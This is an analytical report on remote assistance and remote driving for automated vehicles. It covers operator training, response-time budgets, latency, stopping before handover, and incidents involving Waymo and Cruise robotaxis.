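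Hans and Adamy followed 25 trainees over 14,292 km between August 2023 and December 2024. A safety driver in each car could override the trainee. The researchers counted 183 interventions that resulted from a trainee's error, excluding those that resulted from technical failures or other people's mistakes.

That is one intervention every 78 km on average, but the rate was highest among trainees who had driven less than 200 km remotely. These beginners were notable for braking late at signs and reacting late to other road users and obstacles. The rate fell steeply until about 400 km and then levelled off. Most of the errors were mild. The largest severity class, with 104 cases, covered minor traffic violations and situations in which others had to react but did not need an emergency manoeuvre. Only two interventions averted a significant risk of damage to the car.

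The study's totals imply that trainees' average speed rose from about 19 km/h in the first 200 km to about 24 km/h between 500 and 800 km, so slower driving does not explain their improvement.

Some of the improvement may come from changes in who was driving. If all 25 trainees had completed the 800 km the study covers, they would have driven 20,000 km between them, so some contributed little or nothing to the later stages. If the weaker ones left first, the average would have improved even without learning. Safety drivers may also have stepped in sooner when they knew a trainee was new.

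The second study, *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025), measured how smoothly and quickly 14 drivers drove over 24,222 km. Abrupt braking, steering and acceleration became less common up to about 600 km, while average speed rose during the first 300 km and levelled off from about 400 km. These results broadly agree with the first study but do not independently confirm it, because the two studies largely share the same company, city and period, and may share some drivers.

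Hans and colleagues also compared two ways of preparing drivers for an area. One group learned the area's road sections in detail, and the other practised typical scenarios. The group that learned the road sections braked less often and less sharply, but drivers with more than 500 km of experience covered 77 per cent of its distance and only 9 per cent of the other group's. Experience alone could therefore explain much of the difference, so the comparison does not show that learning specific roads works better.

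If each takeover covers 200 metres, as in the short roadworks example, an operator who drives only when an ADS gets stuck would need a thousand takeovers to complete the 200 km of the riskiest stage. Almost all the practice would therefore have to come from training. The Las Vegas drivers also drove from the start of each trip, so they never had to take over a scene that another person or system had been handling.

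### A wrong answer beside a school bus

In the Austin error of January 2026, the agent misread an unclear object in a request that seemed to need only advice. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), four other vehicles passed the bus after the Waymo car stopped and before the agent answered “No”, three of them travelling in the same direction as the bus. The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause.

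The prompt, "Is this a school bus with active signals?", left room for confusion because it combines two questions. "No" is the answer both for a vehicle that is not a school bus and for a school bus with its lights off, so it is unclear from the agent's reply which mistake they made. Separate questions might have shown this. A mistaken "No" is also much more dangerous than a mistaken "Yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing, whereas a mistaken "Yes" delays an empty car for a minute or so. A company could reasonably ask for a second opinion before a "No" releases the car.

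Remote driving would not have solved this problem, because a remote driver who saw no active signals would also have passed the bus. The drivers of the other five vehicles were at the scene and still passed it, whether they misread it or ignored it.

Earlier Waymo violations had a different cause, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An August 2025 software release changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars that were stopping for a school bus then moved off because the ADS calculated that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013* describes one case in which a car stopped and then drove round the front of a bus, close to students who were getting off.

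Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. Eight weeks later, the Austin car stayed stopped and asked for help, so the agent's answer was a separate failure. The regulator's November 2026 inquiry into the recall covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the recorded violations came after the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The regulator has not yet established the causes, and some of those cases may also involve remote staff. Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March.

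All seven companies Senator Markey questioned claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office argued that the Austin case casts doubt on this. Waymo had said of the earlier violations that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Both positions can be true if the companies mean only advice that would cause a collision the ADS can foresee. A wrong “No” beside a school bus would usually not be advice of that kind.

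### The motorway

A motorway has few traffic lights and no pedestrian crossings, parked cars or cyclists. As on a fenced railway, this limits the kinds of event an operator sees but gives no extra time to deal with them. A car at 65 mph covers 290 metres in the ten seconds an operator might take to understand a scene, compared with 33 metres for a cart at Eiheiji.

Waymo began carrying passengers on motorways in November 2025. The following April and May, its cars drove into roadworks 13 times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six of these incidents were in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs for a slip road closure. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo concluded that the ADS had failed to recognise the roadworks, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

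Roadworks are especially dangerous on a motorway because they put workers on a carriageway designed to have no one on foot, where approaching traffic may still be moving fast. Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo car that entered roadworks in May, told CBS News that he saw signs, lights and distant police, and that the car sped up. A passenger may recognise such danger before anyone in the control room does, so an emergency call from the cabin could be one of the operator's few early warnings.

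The recall report mentions no mistake by remote staff. As with the bicycle at Eiheiji, an ADS does not request help with a problem it has not recognised. Waymo's remedy included better software and more scope for remote assistance after a car has entered roadworks, when the operator is already dealing with the consequences of the error. The company also changed how it identifies planned closures. This seems a better use of human judgement, because someone can mark a closure on a map the day before, when no car is approaching it.

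Motorway service resumed on 25 June. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three more Waymo cars drove into roadworks on 5 November, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles in San Francisco that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back the traffic behind them. A car that treats those police vehicles as slow traffic may try to overtake them. Even on a road with few kinds of event, the right response depended on understanding what other people were doing.

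California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company stopped motorway rides in all its markets the same day. Waymo said the recent encounters with roadworks on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries.

Neither remote assistance nor remote driving offers an easy remedy at these speeds. According to Hans and Walter, the car would have to stop before it could receive assistance, possibly in a live lane. They therefore prefer remote driving for roadworks, ideally with the operator taking over while the car is moving, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet established when such a takeover is safe. The Las Vegas studies do not answer this question because they excluded roads with limits above 35 mph. Even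 on the roads they included, drivers had trouble braking to a precise point from higher speeds.

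## How slowing or stopping before handover gives the operator time

A remote operator can help a moving vehicle only by responding before it reaches whatever prompted the request. Training and better displays can shorten the response time, but even a well-prepared person needs several seconds to understand an unfamiliar street. If the operator cannot respond fast enough, the company can have the vehicle slow down or stop before handover.

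### From alert to effect

A response to a request has six steps:

1. The operator notices the alert and breaks off whatever they were doing.
2. They open the right vehicle's view, with its cameras, map and fault messages.
3. They work out what is happening in the scene.
4. They decide what the vehicle should do.
5. They act, by pressing a button, drawing a path or taking hold of a steering wheel.
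6. They wait while the network carries the reply to the vehicle and a fresh picture back.

An operator who was already watching the vehicle has the view open and knows much of the scene before the alert sounds. A remote assistant usually reads the scene, decides, acts and waits once per request, while a remote driver has to keep repeating these steps for as long as the vehicle moves.

Some systems add a check before the operator can act. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a process, based on expert interviews, in which the vehicle must approve the type of control the operator has chosen. If every operator is busy, the request also has to wait before anyone can notice it.

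### Distance divided by speed

All these steps have to fit into the time budget, which runs from the request until a response would be too late. If a vehicle approaches a stationary hazard at constant speed, the budget is at most the distance to the hazard divided by the speed.

At 12 km/h, the limit for the Eiheiji carts, a vehicle takes 9 seconds to reach a hazard 30 metres ahead, compared with about 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h.

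Even these figures are generous, because the vehicle also needs room to brake. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. Gentle braking from 50 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes about 7 seconds and 48 metres. A car 30 metres from a hazard is therefore too close to stop gently and would have to brake at about 3.2 m/s², starting at once. An ADS can stop in time by itself, but only if it brakes without waiting for the operator's answer.

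The last column of the table shows how long an operator has to answer when the hazard is 100 metres ahead and the vehicle must still be able to stop gently.

| Speed | Time to reach a hazard 30 m ahead | Gentle stop at 2 m/s² | Time to answer, hazard 100 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 km/h | 9 s | 1.7 s, 3 m | 29 s |
| 30 km/h | 3.6 s | 4.2 s, 17 m | 10 s |
| 50 km/h | 2.2 s | 6.9 s, 48 m | 3.7 s |
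| 105 km/h (65 mph) | 1 s | 14.5 s, 211 m | None |

Doubling the speed halves the time to the hazard and quadruples the distance the vehicle needs to stop, so the values in the last column fall quickly.

If the hazard is moving towards the vehicle, the two speeds add up. A cyclist riding at 15 km/h towards a cart doing 12 km/h closes a 30-metre gap in 4 seconds, compared with 9 seconds if the cyclist were stationary. Stopping the cart lengthens the 4 seconds to about 7, but the operator's time is still limited because the cyclist keeps approaching.

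### How long it takes to understand a scene

Drivers who take over from automation in their own car react quickly, but they can grab the wheel well before they know what is around them. Researchers usually measure takeover time, which *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. In a simulator study by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers looked up from another task after about half a second and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but took about 3 seconds to check a mirror.

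In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how well people understood a traffic scene after watching it for different lengths of time. They showed 34 people animated clips, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, of a three-lane motorway seen from a car doing about 100 km/h with four or six others around it. After each clip, the viewers placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked how fast each was going relative to their own.

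Viewers placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they felt they could safely take over, and 12 seconds was generally enough. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimated that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness.

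These viewers were drivers, not remote operators, but like operators they had to make sense of an unfamiliar traffic scene on a monitor. Their task was easier in some ways, because they knew exactly what they would have to report, every car kept to its lane at a constant speed, and there were no pedestrians. It was harder in that they had to take in the whole layout, while an operator helping a car behind a parked van may need to establish only one or two facts. The 7 to 12 seconds are therefore a reasonable guide to how long it takes to grasp a whole layout, but not a minimum for every request.

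Operators also need to anticipate what will happen, as well as know where things are. For *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) asked ten people to watch eight videos of real driving and describe what was happening and what might happen next. When participants described the present, 30 per cent of their remarks concerned the road and only 5 per cent concerned pedestrians and other people outside vehicles. When they looked ahead, 43 per cent concerned what their own vehicle would do and 25 per cent concerned what others would do. The researchers acknowledge that the scenes influenced these shares.

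One clip followed a delivery van, and every participant mentioned the company name on it. Some inferred from the name that the driver was looking for somewhere to stop and deliver a parcel. An operator needs to make this kind of inference when a van blocks the lane, and that takes time to notice a detail that no sensor would flag as a hazard.

Better equipment can speed up this step. In experiments for her doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) found that people made faster and more accurate decisions about driving scenes with a virtual-reality headset than with a screen. But adding a rear-view picture to the front camera's view made their situation awareness worse.

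A short replay might help an operator who has not seen what led up to a problem. *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy* describes a test with construction robots that stored recent data and played it back when they needed human help. For that task, the results favoured 5 to 10 seconds of a single video feed. An operator has time to watch such a replay if the vehicle is stationary, but a car still moving at 50 km/h would cover between 70 and 140 metres before the replay ended.

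### A remote driver with a tablet

In *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles*, Li and colleagues (2024) at Newcastle University timed a remote driver's response to a real vehicle, a 40-tonne electric lorry on a delivery route between the Vantec and Nissan sites in north-east England. A safety driver stayed on board. The remote driver sat at a workstation with his hands off the wheel, wearing eye-tracking glasses. In one condition he watched the lorry drive itself, and in the other he read from a tablet he was holding.

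When the operator was watching, he first moved or spoke in response to a request after 2.9 seconds and reached a decision after 6.1 seconds. When he was reading, these times rose to 8.2 and 10.3 seconds. The decision was either a "go" or "no go" at set points on the route or the start of remote driving.

The paper describes these figures as averages but does not give the number of participants. The project's own evaluation, *D33.4 Evaluation Report* (Li, Edwards and colleagues, 2022), gives the same four times to the millisecond and states that the data came from one remote driver. The results therefore cannot show how much drivers differ, or whether this driver would have become quicker with practice.

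Neither document gives the lorry's speed, but this matters less than it seems because, when the automation reached a limit, the lorry stopped before the remote driver was asked to take over. Newcastle University's press release about the study, *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024), described the delay as “posing significant safety risks”. An extra 5.3 seconds is mainly a longer wait if the lorry has already stopped, whereas a vehicle still moving at 50 km/h travels another 74 metres in that time.

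The whole delay appears to have come before the driver first reacted. From his first reaction to his decision, he took 3.2 seconds when he had been watching and only 2.1 seconds when he had been reading. Part of the delay was the time he needed to put down the tablet, as the researchers point out. He may also have been studying the screens while his hands were still full, so the time before his first reaction may have included some of the time he needed to understand the situation.

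The alert may have been easy to miss. One of the six people the project interviewed recalled a message in the bottom left-hand corner of the screen and thought it made no sound, although the evaluation report describes the interface as visual and auditory. Another interviewee said he would not authorise the lorry to proceed without the safety driver's agreement. If the remote driver in the timed trials did the same, he spent some of his decision time talking to the safety driver, which an operator of an empty vehicle could not do.

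He was also responsible for only one lorry, and its pictures were on his screens throughout, so he never had to find the right vehicle. In the press release, Phil Blythe, one of the researchers, says he expects a remote driver to oversee several driverless lorries. That driver would often be looking at something else when a request came, as the driver here was when he was reading, but would also have to open the right view.

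### Delay in the video and the controls

The delay in a modern link is short compared with these human times. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured it in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, using a prototype car in Luxembourg and commercial mobile networks. They lit a small lamp in front of the car's camera and recorded when the light appeared on the operator's screen. They also fitted motion sensors to both steering wheels to time how long the car's wheel took to follow the operator's.

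On 5G, the picture took a median of 190 milliseconds to reach the screen and the car's wheel took 311 milliseconds to respond, for a total of about half a second. The results on 4G were only about 20 milliseconds slower.

The networks differed so little because they caused little of the delay. They took about 15 milliseconds to carry the video and about 10 to carry the steering command. The researchers attributed some 120 milliseconds to the camera and 270 to the motor and controls that turned the wheel. They estimated both by subtracting everything they could measure from the total, so the exact split is uncertain. But a faster camera and steering system would clearly have cut this car's delay more than a faster network would.

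The car was parked during the tests because cables connected the sensors, so the results don't show what happens when a vehicle drives through patchy coverage. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, sent video from a vehicle driving round Modena, Italy, at an average of 30 km/h. They transmitted it simultaneously over 5G and a short-range link to roadside units. The short-range link dropped out wherever the vehicle left the units' coverage, but 5G kept the video going. Earlier research they cite found that remote drivers cope better with a small, steady delay than with one that keeps changing.

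Experts disagree about how much delay a remote driver can tolerate. Jernberg and Andersson (2025), in *Operating in the Unknown*, found published limits ranging from 170 to 700 milliseconds, depending on the speed, the task and the driver's skill. Some limits come from fields far from driving. One source Provost and colleagues cite for a 500-millisecond limit is a 2002 study of multiplayer computer games.

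In simulator experiments, Jernberg and Andersson had 114 people drive the same course with delays of up to 289 milliseconds. The researchers judged that delay manageable after a short learning period, and only three of the participants who had not been told about it said they had felt a lag. However, participants learned where the hazards were by driving repeated laps, and an operator would not have that knowledge on an unfamiliar street. One participant reported braking everywhere a car could come out.

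Delay matters most to remote drivers, because they steer continuously from delayed video. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, measured an average video delay of 202 milliseconds, during which a vehicle at 30 km/h travels 1.7 metres. They concluded that their system was suitable for remote driving below 20 km/h. They based this engineering judgement on the delay and did not test how often drivers made mistakes above that speed.

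### Moving, slowing or stopping

These measurements give a rough estimate of how early a car must send its request. The Newcastle driver needed 6.1 seconds to decide when he was watching and 10.3 when he was reading. Adding half a second for the link, as on the Luxembourg prototype, gives 6.6 and 10.8 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 92 metres in the shorter time and 150 in the longer. To leave room for a gentle stop, the car must send the request about 140 metres before the hazard if the operator is attentive and 200 metres if the operator is distracted.

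A vehicle on a path at 12 km/h takes 9 seconds to travel 30 metres. The watching driver, responding in 6.6 seconds, would still have enough room to brake, but the reading driver would respond too late. At Eiheiji's distances, low speed therefore makes it possible to hand over control while the vehicle is moving, but only if someone is paying attention.

The next table compares three handover designs for a car at 50 km/h that sends its request 100 metres before a blocked lane. As before, the operator's time to answer leaves the car enough room to stop gently.

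| Design | What the car does | Time to answer | Steps it relieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover while moving | Continues at 50 km/h | 3.7 s | None |
| Slowing first | Brakes gently to 20 km/h and continues | 13.5 s | More time for every step; less distance lost to network delay |
| Stopping first | Stops after 6.9 s, 52 m short of the blockage | No limit set by the blockage | Removes the deadline from every step; delay hardly matters until the car moves again |

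Handover while moving keeps traffic flowing and spares passengers an unexplained stop, but the operator then needs another way to gain time. Constant watching would nearly eliminate the time needed to notice the alert and open the view, but it would occupy the operator full-time. The other option is for the car to request help earlier. If a map already shows the roadworks and the car sends its request 500 metres ahead, the operator has 32 seconds at 50 km/h and 10 seconds at 65 mph. This works for planned closures but not for a lorry that has just shed its load.

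Slowing first increases the time available from 3.7 to 13.5 seconds in this example, enough for the Newcastle driver in either condition. It also reduces how far the car travels during a half-second network delay, from 6.9 metres at 50 km/h to 2.8 metres at 20 km/h, which is about the speed at which Testouri and colleagues consider remote driving feasible. But the operator still has a deadline, and the view keeps changing while they study it. If they do not answer in time, the car must stop by itself.

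In practice, a car can combine slowing and stopping by sending its request as it begins to brake and continuing to brake until it receives an answer. At 2 m/s², it would have slowed to about 6 km/h by the time the watching Newcastle driver decided, and would have been stationary for over three seconds by the time the reading driver did. Passengers would avoid most of the stop only if the operator answered very quickly. Sending the request early would still be worthwhile, because the operator could use the seven seconds of braking to open the view and start assessing the scene.

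In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, the operator similarly connects and assesses the situation, then takes over once the vehicle has reached a safe state. The experts expected this would usually be a standstill.

Stopping before handover is the only design in which the vehicle's own movement doesn't limit how long the operator can take. The operator can watch a replay, zoom in on a sign or ask a colleague. A request can also wait for a free operator without the vehicle getting any closer to the hazard. The stop may cause trouble for others, though. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses incidents in which emergency crews had to deal with stranded vehicles.

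Stopping the car removes the deadline, but an operator facing an ambiguous scene must still perceive the same signals and guess what people will do next. In Austin, the agent gave the wrong answer about the school bus although the Waymo car was already stopped. The extra time helps only if operators use it, and a company that rewards quick answers could lose much of the benefit.

Stopping also postpones the danger from a wrong "go" until the vehicle moves off, and the scene may have changed by then. If a child walks out from behind the bus after the operator has checked but before the car moves, the approval is out of date. An ADS that detects the child should brake anyway. A remote driver pulling away has to notice the child on video that is already a fifth of a second old, and the car then takes roughly another third of a second to respond if its controls are as slow as the Luxembourg prototype's.

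### What experiments have compared

No published experiment appears to have directly compared how remote operators take over moving and stopped vehicles. In the Newcastle trial, the lorry stopped before every takeover, and the researchers varied only what the driver was doing beforehand. Jernberg and Andersson varied the delay, and Mutzenich varied the display. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary remote assistance, but it compared three ways of guiding automated vehicles past roadworks, with 23 participants handling up to four requests at once.

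The nearest evidence comes from drivers inside the vehicle. In a simulator study by Gold and colleagues, people who had 5 seconds before reaching a stationary object braked and steered more abruptly than people who had 7. Samuel and colleagues (2016) gave drivers 4 to 12 seconds' warning. Drivers with at least 8 seconds spotted a place where a pedestrian might be hidden as reliably as drivers who had been in control all along. Lu and colleagues, who summarise both experiments, also cite simulator research suggesting that drivers may need 20 to 40 seconds after taking over to control the vehicle steadily.

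These results support giving people more time, and therefore slowing down. They are weaker evidence for stopping, because the cars kept moving and the drivers could act at once, without a network between them and the car. Remote operators would probably gain at least as much from extra time, since they start with a poorer view of the scene and know less about what has just happened.

Depth is harder to judge through a stationary camera, so stopping could also make some things harder to see. But a stationary camera makes it easier to see what is moving and how fast, and the viewers in Lu and colleagues' experiment found speed much harder to judge than position. Stopping may well help an operator decide whether to cross in front of traffic and slightly hinder one judging the width of a gap.

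An experiment could settle this by showing the same operators the same scenes from a moving, a slowing and a stationary vehicle. It would have to measure errors as well as response times. Operators who know that the vehicle is stationary may take longer to reply, which would be worthwhile only if they also made fewer errors.

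## When a stopped vehicle creates new problems

Stopping before handover gives a remote operator more time, but that alone doesn't make the handover safe. The argument for stopping also needs four things to be true:

1. The vehicle can stop in time, without causing a collision by the way it brakes.
2. The place where it stops is safe.
3. Nobody comes to harm while it waits.
4. Whoever restarts it, whether a person or the software, judges correctly that it can go.

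When a cart at Eiheiji stops from walking pace and leaves room for cyclists to pass, it nearly meets the first three conditions. Robotaxis on public roads have failed to meet each of them.

### Braking too hard or too late

In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, whose cars sometimes braked inappropriately hard or stopped and stayed where they were. At that point the regulator had three reports of vehicles rear-ending Cruise cars that had braked hard. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 7,632 hard-braking events and concludes that Cruise cars contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

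That is about one crash for every 760 hard stops. NHTSA selected the events by measures such as deceleration, without checking whether the car had good reason to brake, so the figure isn't a failure rate for needless braking. In its recall, Cruise traced some of the unexpected braking to wrong predictions about vehicles following close behind, which also have the least room to react. A car that slows early and gently for a handover avoids most of this danger.

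Sometimes there is no time to brake early. A Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old student who had run out from between two vehicles in a queue, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car was travelling at 17 mph, well under the 25 mph limit, and a gentle stop from that speed takes about 14 metres. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, so it remains open whether the car could have stopped in time.

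### Where the vehicle comes to rest

NHTSA also reviewed cases of immobilised cars, using information from Cruise and five other operators. It found that the risk depended heavily on where the car stood and that automatic hazard lights helped others notice the car. None of the cases it reviewed had led to a crash or injury. This is the best official evidence that most stopping places are safe enough.

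Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a later case in which a Waymo car stopped in a live lane at an entrance to the US 101 motorway. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles drove round it without trouble. The driver of a Honda SUV then tried to do the same and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

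The Honda's driver made the error, but was manoeuvring because of the stationary car. Each extra driver who has to go round a stopped car could make a similar mistake. On that slip road, a vehicle went round the car about every half-minute. If an operator had released the stopped car after ten seconds, probably at most one driver would have had to pass it.

In a notice quoted in IndustryWeek's *US Probing GM's Autonomous Driving Unit After Incidents*, NHTSA warned that drivers may swerve into the oncoming lane to avoid a stationary robotaxi. At a junction, a stopped car can block several streams of traffic at once and hide pedestrians from turning drivers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported congestion from Waymo cars stranded when a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights. A car stopped on a pedestrian crossing may force people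 to walk round it into the next lane. Stopping on a level crossing would be worse still, because the operator would have only until the next train to resolve the problem.

Nobody can yet say how common bad stops are. The CPUC, the California commission that regulates paid robotaxi rides, defines a “stoppage event” as one in which a vehicle is stopped when it should be moving. For years it did not require companies to report these events in detail, but newer filings include them. Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, an independent tracker, lists 935 stoppage entries and 50,433 trip entries for driverless cars run by the robotaxi company Zoox in the second quarter of 2026.

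Dividing trips by stoppages gives one stoppage for every 54 trips, but the two counts may not cover the same driving. Zoox's cars with a driver aboard have 671 stoppage entries and only 771 trips, which would mean a stoppage on nearly every trip. Many of these stoppages probably happened on test drives without passengers. A stoppage in a quiet side street also counts the same as one on a motorway slip road.

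### Harm without a crash

NHTSA's notice opening the Cruise investigation lists two dangers besides collisions. A passenger may get out of a stranded car into traffic, and the car may obstruct emergency vehicles. The AI Incident Database reproduces the notice in *Cruise Taxis' Sudden Braking Allegedly Put People at Risk* (2022).

A car that holds up an ambulance can delay a patient's care by several minutes, even if the car hits nothing and the patient is streets away. NHTSA's finding that immobilised cars caused no crashes or injuries would probably not account for that harm. The remote operator may not know about the delay either, because they are focused on whatever made the car stop, which is usually in front, while the emergency vehicle may be behind.

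Stranded passengers give the operator a second task. A passenger who has waited two minutes in a stationary car with no driver may well open the door, so the operator may need to speak to them before dealing with the road. On a motorway, speaking to the passenger could be the more urgent task.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from reports Cruise had commissioned. The pedestrian had entered the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane, and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

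| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | A Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| 0.8 s before | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.2 s after | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s after | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s after | It sets off to pull over, with her underneath |
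| Within 5 s | Remote assistance staff connect to the car |
| 8.8 s after | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane. It stopped after hitting her, and if it had stayed there, it would not have dragged her. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software decided whether to stay put or pull out of traffic based on the type of collision, including where the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. It classified this frontal impact as a side impact and chose to pull over. The car stopped after 20 feet because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

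The drive to the kerb was a minimal risk manoeuvre, intended to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that SAE's standard defines this condition as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily one with the lowest possible risk. The safest action for a car with a person underneath it was to stay where it was. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the impact and asked the remote staff to keep the car there while they freed the woman.

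The remote staff could hardly have prevented the dragging. They connected when the car was already moving, at most seven seconds before it stopped again. In the Newcastle trial, the lorry driver took 6.1 seconds to reach a decision even when he had been watching all along.

If the car had waited, the staff might have had the information they needed. An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise filed with the California commission (Cruise, 2024), cites a Cruise employee's notes of interviews with the remote staff. According to these notes, one operator saw “ped flung onto hood of AV” and heard the bumps. The law firm could not question the two operators whose accounts it cites, because one declined and the other did not respond. The car's left camera also showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout.

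Koopman concludes that the car should have waited briefly for remote assistance after the collision, even if that meant blocking traffic. The case for this is strong, but waiting would not have guaranteed the right decision, because staff who judged the crash minor could also have approved a pullover. The remote staff described it as a “minor collision”, and Cruise's incident team first graded it on that basis. A bystander called the emergency services after two minutes, but there is no sign that the remote staff did.

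In Santa Monica, the Waymo car stayed where it had stopped until a remote agent directed it to the kerb. The agent's judgement was easier because the child had got up and walked to the kerb herself.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because critics had attacked the company when stranded cars blocked traffic earlier. That motive is conjecture, but a rule that gets cars out of live lanes as fast as possible also makes them move when their software has the least information about the people around them.

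Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had driven just over five million miles in total. At a constant rate within that range, the chance of at least one such crash in five million miles is about 5 to 40 per cent, so the crash is compatible with Cruise's estimate but fits the higher crash rate better. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car in the same situation would stay still.

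### Restarting too soon

Software can also make mistakes when restarting a vehicle after an ordinary stop, as Waymo's did beside school buses before a corrective update in November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Austin's school district counted five more incidents that month after the update. Another occurred on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

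In the Austin case of January 2026, the car restarted because a remote agent gave a wrong answer. No one outside the companies can calculate the rate of such errors, because all seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

An operator looking at a stationary car may feel pressure to get it moving. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, took methods for analysing human error in industries such as nuclear power and adapted them to remote operators. They list perceived urgency, perceived severity and a sense of responsibility for the decision among the influences on an operator's performance. They also warn that operators may not have enough time in real traffic to judge how risky a situation is. Their list is theoretical, and they did not measure how much each influence affects performance.

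### The longer it stands, the likelier people are to act

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a Coventry University study, measured part of this pressure. In the study, 24 people acted as remote monitors, each watching simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. The vehicles were shown in videos of driving around Coventry and stopped occasionally, for about 20 seconds on average.

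Participants had to notice when a vehicle was stuck and assign it to an imaginary second operator. They could not steer or advise the vehicle themselves. Most stops needed no help, because the vehicle was waiting at traffic lights, in a queue, or for pedestrians or passengers. The researchers designed the other stops to prompt an intervention, and these lasted 51 seconds on average. The vehicle might signal for help, stay put after the lights turned green, or stop for no apparent reason.

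Participants were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still. The correlation between the length of a stop and the proportion of participants who intervened was 0.828, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Stop length statistically accounts for about 69 per cent of the variation in that proportion.

The link between longer stops and intervention may partly reflect real need, since the stops designed to prompt help were also long. But even among stops that needed no help, those in which somebody intervened were longer, lasting 30 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for all such stops.

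| Reason for a stop that needed no help | Share of unnecessary interventions | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers getting in or out | 53.7% | 45.2 s |
| Traffic lights | 22.4% | 21.0 s |
| Congestion | 17.4% | 21.7 s |
| Pedestrians on the road | 6.4% | 12.3 s |

Passenger stops were by far the longest, which alone may explain their large share. Participants also attributed it to the video, which showed only the road ahead, so they could not tell whether a passenger was loading a suitcase or had never turned up. One said that a deliberate stop began to look like a malfunction as time passed without news.

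### An alert that worked by reassuring people

Each vehicle's video had a coloured border. Green meant the vehicle was not stopped, amber meant it had stopped but probably only temporarily, and red meant it might be unable to continue. The border turned amber when a vehicle had been still for ten seconds. Each video also had a timer and a short text giving the reason for the stop.

Bogg and Birrell predicted that participants would miss more vehicles that needed help if the amber alert did not appear. To test this, they withheld the alert during one vehicle's last stop in each trial, so the border did not change colour even though the vehicle stood for much longer than ten seconds. Half of these stops called for help and half did not.

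Participants intervened significantly more often without the alert, both when the vehicle needed help (p = .004) and when it did not (p = .002).

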